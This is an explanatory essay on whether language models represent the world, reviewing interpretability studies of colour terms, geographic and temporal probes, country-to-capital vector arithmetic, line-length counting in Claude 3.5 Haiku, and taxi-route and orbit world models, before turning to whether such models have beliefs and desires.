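Directions can matter as well as distances. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) gave the example "Paris − France + Italy = Rome". If "France" is at (1, 1) and "Paris" is at (2, 4), the step from country to capital is (1, 3). The same step from "Italy" at (3, 1) leads to (4, 4), and "Rome" should be the nearest word to that point. Like the coactivation of place cells, these relations don't depend on where the units physically are.

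### Colours, places and dates

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three models trained only on text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, arrange colour words as people see colours. They compared the models' activity for 18 colour terms with CIELAB, a scheme that gives each colour three coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. As in Shepard and Chipman's study of the shapes of American states, the comparison concerns relations between internal states, such as whether the activity for "violet" is more like the activity for "purple" than like the activity for "olive".

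Williams describes the match they found as modest but statistically significant. Two much simpler methods also produced a match. One was fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based largely on the words near it, and the other used counts of which words occur together. Some of the structure of colour can therefore be recovered from patterns of word use without a large network.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for what they called a literal map of the world. They took existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and trained only the probes, so the structure they found came from the models' ordinary training on text. Williams says incorrectly that they trained the models on a dataset about places and events.

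They ran tens of thousands of names through each model and recorded the activity at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes on this activity to predict latitude and longitude for places, and a date for people, works and headlines. They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training. The scores below are for the largest Llama-2 model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

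| Names | Number | Score (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

More complicated probes did little better. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made almost no difference, so the information was present even without that request.

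Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might be in the probe instead of the model. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country is and output, for example, 46 degrees north for anything in France and 36 degrees north for anything in Japan. It would put Paris and Marseille at the same spot but still score well across the whole world.

They therefore trained probes on every country but one and tested them on the country left out. They measured error as the proportion of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had not seen the country. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction from the other countries but at the wrong position. For boroughs of New York that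 the probe had not seen, the error was 0.433, not much better than chance.

Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own layout, whose coordinates the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They admitted that the model might instead have a hierarchy of categories, such as "in Europe" or "on the coast", which don't follow national borders.

### Accidents and by-products

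The same activation spaces also resemble things that nobody thinks they represent. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) compared the layout of words in language models with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. After they aligned the two layouts, the right word was among the ten model words nearest to a scan up to about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance. The match is impressive, but it doesn't make the models represent the blood flow that the scans measure.

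Williams describes two ways a layout could match part of the world without representing it. The first is by accident, since Newman showed how easily structures match. Gurnee and Tegmark found a match that extended to thousands of names the probe had not seen and was clearer in larger models, which makes an accident less likely.

The second is as a by-product of another match. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that partly reflect how the colours look, so if a model's activity matches the patterns of word use, it will also match the colours, at least roughly. But the model might depend only on the match with word use. Similarly, a copyist might reproduce a map of a valley because she likes the pattern. Her copy would match the valley only because the original did, and she would have done her job just as well if the original had been wrong.

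The results from fastText and the word counts make this a plausible account of the colour study. The case of places is less clear. Gurnee and Tegmark report that earlier attempts to recover locations from which words occur together covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The large models did much better, but they can also capture subtler patterns of word use than a table of counts can, so their higher scores don't by themselves rule out a by-product.

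To decide between these possibilities, Williams adapts Shea's conditions on shared structure. One condition, *causal sensitivity*, requires that later processing in the model respond to the relations among the points. The other, *success relevance*, requires that how well the model does its task depend on how well those relations match the relevant part of the world. In Williams's example of a case that meets only the first condition, distances among the states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its own states, the match doesn't help to explain how the frog gets fed.

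### The step from a country to its capital

Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that models use what the probes detect. One unit in the smallest Llama-2 model tended to be more active for recent works of art and entertainment than for older ones. They held its activity at various levels while the model completed a sentence saying that a certain work "was written in 19", and this changed the decade the model predicted. The unit's level therefore affects the prediction, as the length of a thermometer's column can affect a switch, but the experiment doesn't show that the model compares one level with another.

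Williams finds better evidence of sensitivity to relations in a study of capital cities. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave a small model, GPT2-Medium, the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. They worked out which word the model would have produced if it had stopped after each layer. After layer 18 the word was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw". In between, part of layer 19 had added a list of numbers, *o*, to the activity *x*:

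x′ = x + o

They then used the same *o* in contexts unrelated to capitals. For example, they gave the model a string that repeated "table mug free China", so that it would predict "China" next. When they replaced the updates from several later layers with *o*, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

They tried this with 248 countries and territories. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth to about third among the model's candidates for the next word, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the intervention had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the model had not learned the capitals of countries that people seldom write about. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Similar interventions failed less often with American states (20 per cent) and the past tense of verbs (19 per cent), and least often with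 capitalising words (4 per cent).

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) reports a similar effect in ordinary sentences with a larger model, GPT-J. When the researchers added a country-to-capital vector while the model continued a sentence about visiting Belarus, the model wrote that the traveller was in Minsk.

The same addition can work for many countries only if each capital's point lies in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same distance from its country's point. The arrangement of the points therefore helps explain how the method succeeds. The experiment does not establish Williams's speculation that the model measures the step from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt and takes the same step from "Poland". That would mean comparing two states, as the recorder in the greenhouse does. GPT2-Medium may instead have learned a fixed step during training and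 added it whenever a prompt called for a capital. Merullo and colleagues also found that this mechanism seems to play no part when the answer is already in the prompt.

The structure also preserves only one relation, that between a country and its capital. It does not encode where the capital is or how far it is from other capitals. In this respect, it is more like the association a bee forms between yellow and nectar than like a map. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for relations that pair things one to one, as countries pair with capitals.

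### If Poland moved its capital

Even if a model is sensitive to these relations, they might match either the facts about capitals or the patterns of word use. Williams separates the two by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it for a while and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people would write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

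So the success condition depends on which task the model has. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams identifies the task by looking at the model's training, and he thinks human feedback can give a model the task of getting the facts right. But his own example shows that this is fragile, because raters who haven't heard about the move will keep rewarding "Warsaw".

A model trained only to predict text could still use facts to do so. Suppose it has to continue an essay by a pupil who is bad at geography. It might start from the true capitals and then work out which mistakes the pupil would make, or it might rely only on patterns of word use. Capitals matter to predicting text only because people write about them. Shea requires that a correspondence explain success *directly*, so unless the model does start from the true capitals, his requirement favours the view that its states represent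 what people write.

Yetman would object to including success in the definition, but without it Williams would need another reason to choose the capitals over the words for them.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses the real relation between countries and capitals or the patterns of word use. Researchers would adjust the layout of the model's activation space to fit first one and then the other more closely. The two differ in places, because people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. If the model relies on the facts at some layer, adjusting that layer to fit the facts should improve its performance more than adjusting it to fit word use. Better performance would mean more accurate text prediction for a model trained only on text, and more true answers for one trained to be truthful.

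In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in activation space that correspond to latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved the activity for each city towards or away from the position implied by its real coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

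Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so by his account the experimenters should have scored them on likely answers instead of true ones. The experimenters also didn't test the match with word use for comparison.

An intervention that moves the activity for Tokyo to a point that suggests somewhere in Brazil may not distinguish icons from indicators, because it makes the state for Tokyo itself wrong. The model may get the country wrong for that reason alone, just as a switch controlled by a thermometer goes off at the wrong temperature if someone stretches the thermometer's column. Artiga's test requires researchers to weaken the relations among states while each state still stands for the right thing. Questions that depend on distance, such as which of two cities is closer to a third, would also help. A model that answers by comparing points should get some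 of these questions wrong when the distances among the points change, even if it can still name the country of every city.

### Counting characters in a line

A better candidate for an icon comes from a simpler task, predicting where a line of text will end. Language models have to do this because much of their training text has lines of a fixed width. Unlike a person, who can see the edge of the page, a model receives only a series of numbers standing for words and parts of words, so it has to work out how many characters they contain.

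Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model could usually predict where the breaks would come. To do so, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and check whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

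A linear probe could read the count from the model's activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warned that this did not show that the model keeps the count along a straight line. When they averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the points formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation. Together, ten features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts. One responded to counts between about 35 and 55, and the next to counts between about 45 and 65. The researchers compared these features to place cells, which divide up a path in a similar way.

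The model has another curve for line widths, and it compares the two curves using *attention heads*, components that compare the activity at different positions in the text and pass information between them. A simplified version with a circle shows the principle. Suppose a count of *c* characters lies at an angle of 2*c* degrees, and a width of *k* characters at 2*k* degrees. A head that turns one circle by 10 degrees before comparing them will give the score:

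cos(2k − 2c − 10)

The score is highest, at 1, when *k* − *c* = 5, meaning five characters remain. This happens at a count of 45 in a line of 50 and at a count of 75 in a line of 80. At a count of 20 in a line of 50, the score is 0.64. Several heads with different offsets can together estimate how much room is left.

Like the recorder in the greenhouse, the head therefore responds to the difference between two states, not just to either one, which is what defenders of icons wanted to find.

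The researchers also removed the part of the activity that contains the curve, which had a large effect only where a line break came next. In a passage whose last word ended at the 42nd character, they subtracted the average activity for that count and added the average for another, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting. These matter for the question of misrepresentation because the model can be wrong about its position in a line without anyone altering its activity.

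This structure comes close to meeting both of Williams's conditions. The model's processing responds to relations among the points, and the model predicts the line breaks well because those relations match the actual character counts. Training on text alone rewards getting these counts right, because they are facts about text. The study gives good reason to think that a language model can have a working icon, but it doesn't show that the model has an icon of anything other than text.

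Some later results suggest that the exact shape of the curve matters less than the original study implies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a spiral part of the activity for character counts made little difference over the usual range of widths, although errors grew as the lines got wider. It also compares two versions of a model, one given extra training on the task itself and the other trained to follow the shape. The first had an error of 4.6 characters and the second 7.3, even though the second fitted a spiral better over the full range of counts (an R² of 0.34 against 0.19). The more accurate version may be using some other arrangement of the same counts, which could still be an icon, since an icon doesn't need any particular shape so long as the relations the model uses are right.

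### Taxi routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether good predictions require a coherent inner model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks of the kind used in language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks learned to give turn-by-turn directions between intersections, and almost every turn was legal. A probe could also identify the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

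The researchers then tested whether the networks' predictions fitted any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. The map implied by a network's directions included streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over others. The networks also handled detours poorly. Vafa told *MIT News* that closing just 1 per cent of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

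A driver with a good map could find a way around most closures. The networks seem to have had reliable information about their location but no consistent layout connecting places, so they were better at indicating than at modelling. Networks trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes, presumably because their training data covered more of the ways streets connect. But the map implied by one of these networks still included impossible streets.

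In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, gravitational force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The formulas the program found were nothing like this, and they varied with the solar systems the researchers used.

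This result is compatible with an inner model of the orbits, because a network could have a structure that matches their shapes and none that matches the forces. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of force, and his description is a good model of their paths. The experiment does show that we can't infer a particular inner model from accurate predictions, however natural that model seems to us. The taxi study is a more serious problem for the claim that a network has a map, because a map has to provide a consistent layout of streets.

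Both studies used networks trained for the purpose on a single kind of sequence, so neither examined what a large language model knows about places. But they show a limit of studies like Gurnee and Tegmark's. A probe that recovers each city's location tests the states one at a time, and the model's answers to questions about routes and distances might still contradict one another.

### From content to belief and desire

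Even if researchers found that a language model's states represent cities, and that the model uses the distances among them, they would still need to ask whether the model believes anything about cities. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question of whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts: whether a system has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has robust dispositions to act.

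They are confident about the first part. They argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories: the states carry information, they affect behaviour, the system reasons with them in familiar ways, their structure mirrors what they represent, and a process of selection produced them. For the condition about structure, they cite studies of how models represent colour and direction. Williams's argument suggests that they accept this condition as met too quickly. A layout that mirrors colours may be a by-product of word use, and it is weak evidence of representation until someone shows that the model uses it and that its match with real colours explains the model's success.

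On the second part, Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of what it does. *Representationalists* hold that beliefs and desires are internal representations that play certain roles. Both views tie beliefs and desires to action. A fuel gauge may represent an empty tank, but it doesn't act on that representation. A person who believes that a shop is open and wants some milk will tend to go there, and will take another road if the usual one is closed.

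It is hard to tell whether a language model has goals, because most of what it does is produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question is whether its outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. Suppose a chatbot recommends the cheaper of two flights, but recommends the more expensive one when a user lists the same flights in a different order. It may represent both prices accurately, but we would have little reason to say that it wants to save the user money. We would have more reason if it recommended the cheaper flight however the user put the question, and looked for another when the first sold out. Goldstein and Levinstein found some evidence of such plans in studies of models playing games, but did not think it decisive.

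Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting states track its position in a line and affect whether it starts a new one. They don't show that it wants tidy margins, because the same states would help it to continue a well-set page or to imitate a careless typist.

Even if language models have beliefs and desires, part of the question about whether they have minds remains open. Goldstein and Levinstein focus on beliefs and desires partly because some philosophers think a being can be harmed if its desires can be frustrated, but they allow that moral standing may also require consciousness. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Attributing agency to a system doesn't automatically imply that it has experience.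 None of the experiments on activation space was designed to detect experience, and neither Dretske's theory of indicators nor Ramsey's theory of models requires a state to be felt in order to represent something.
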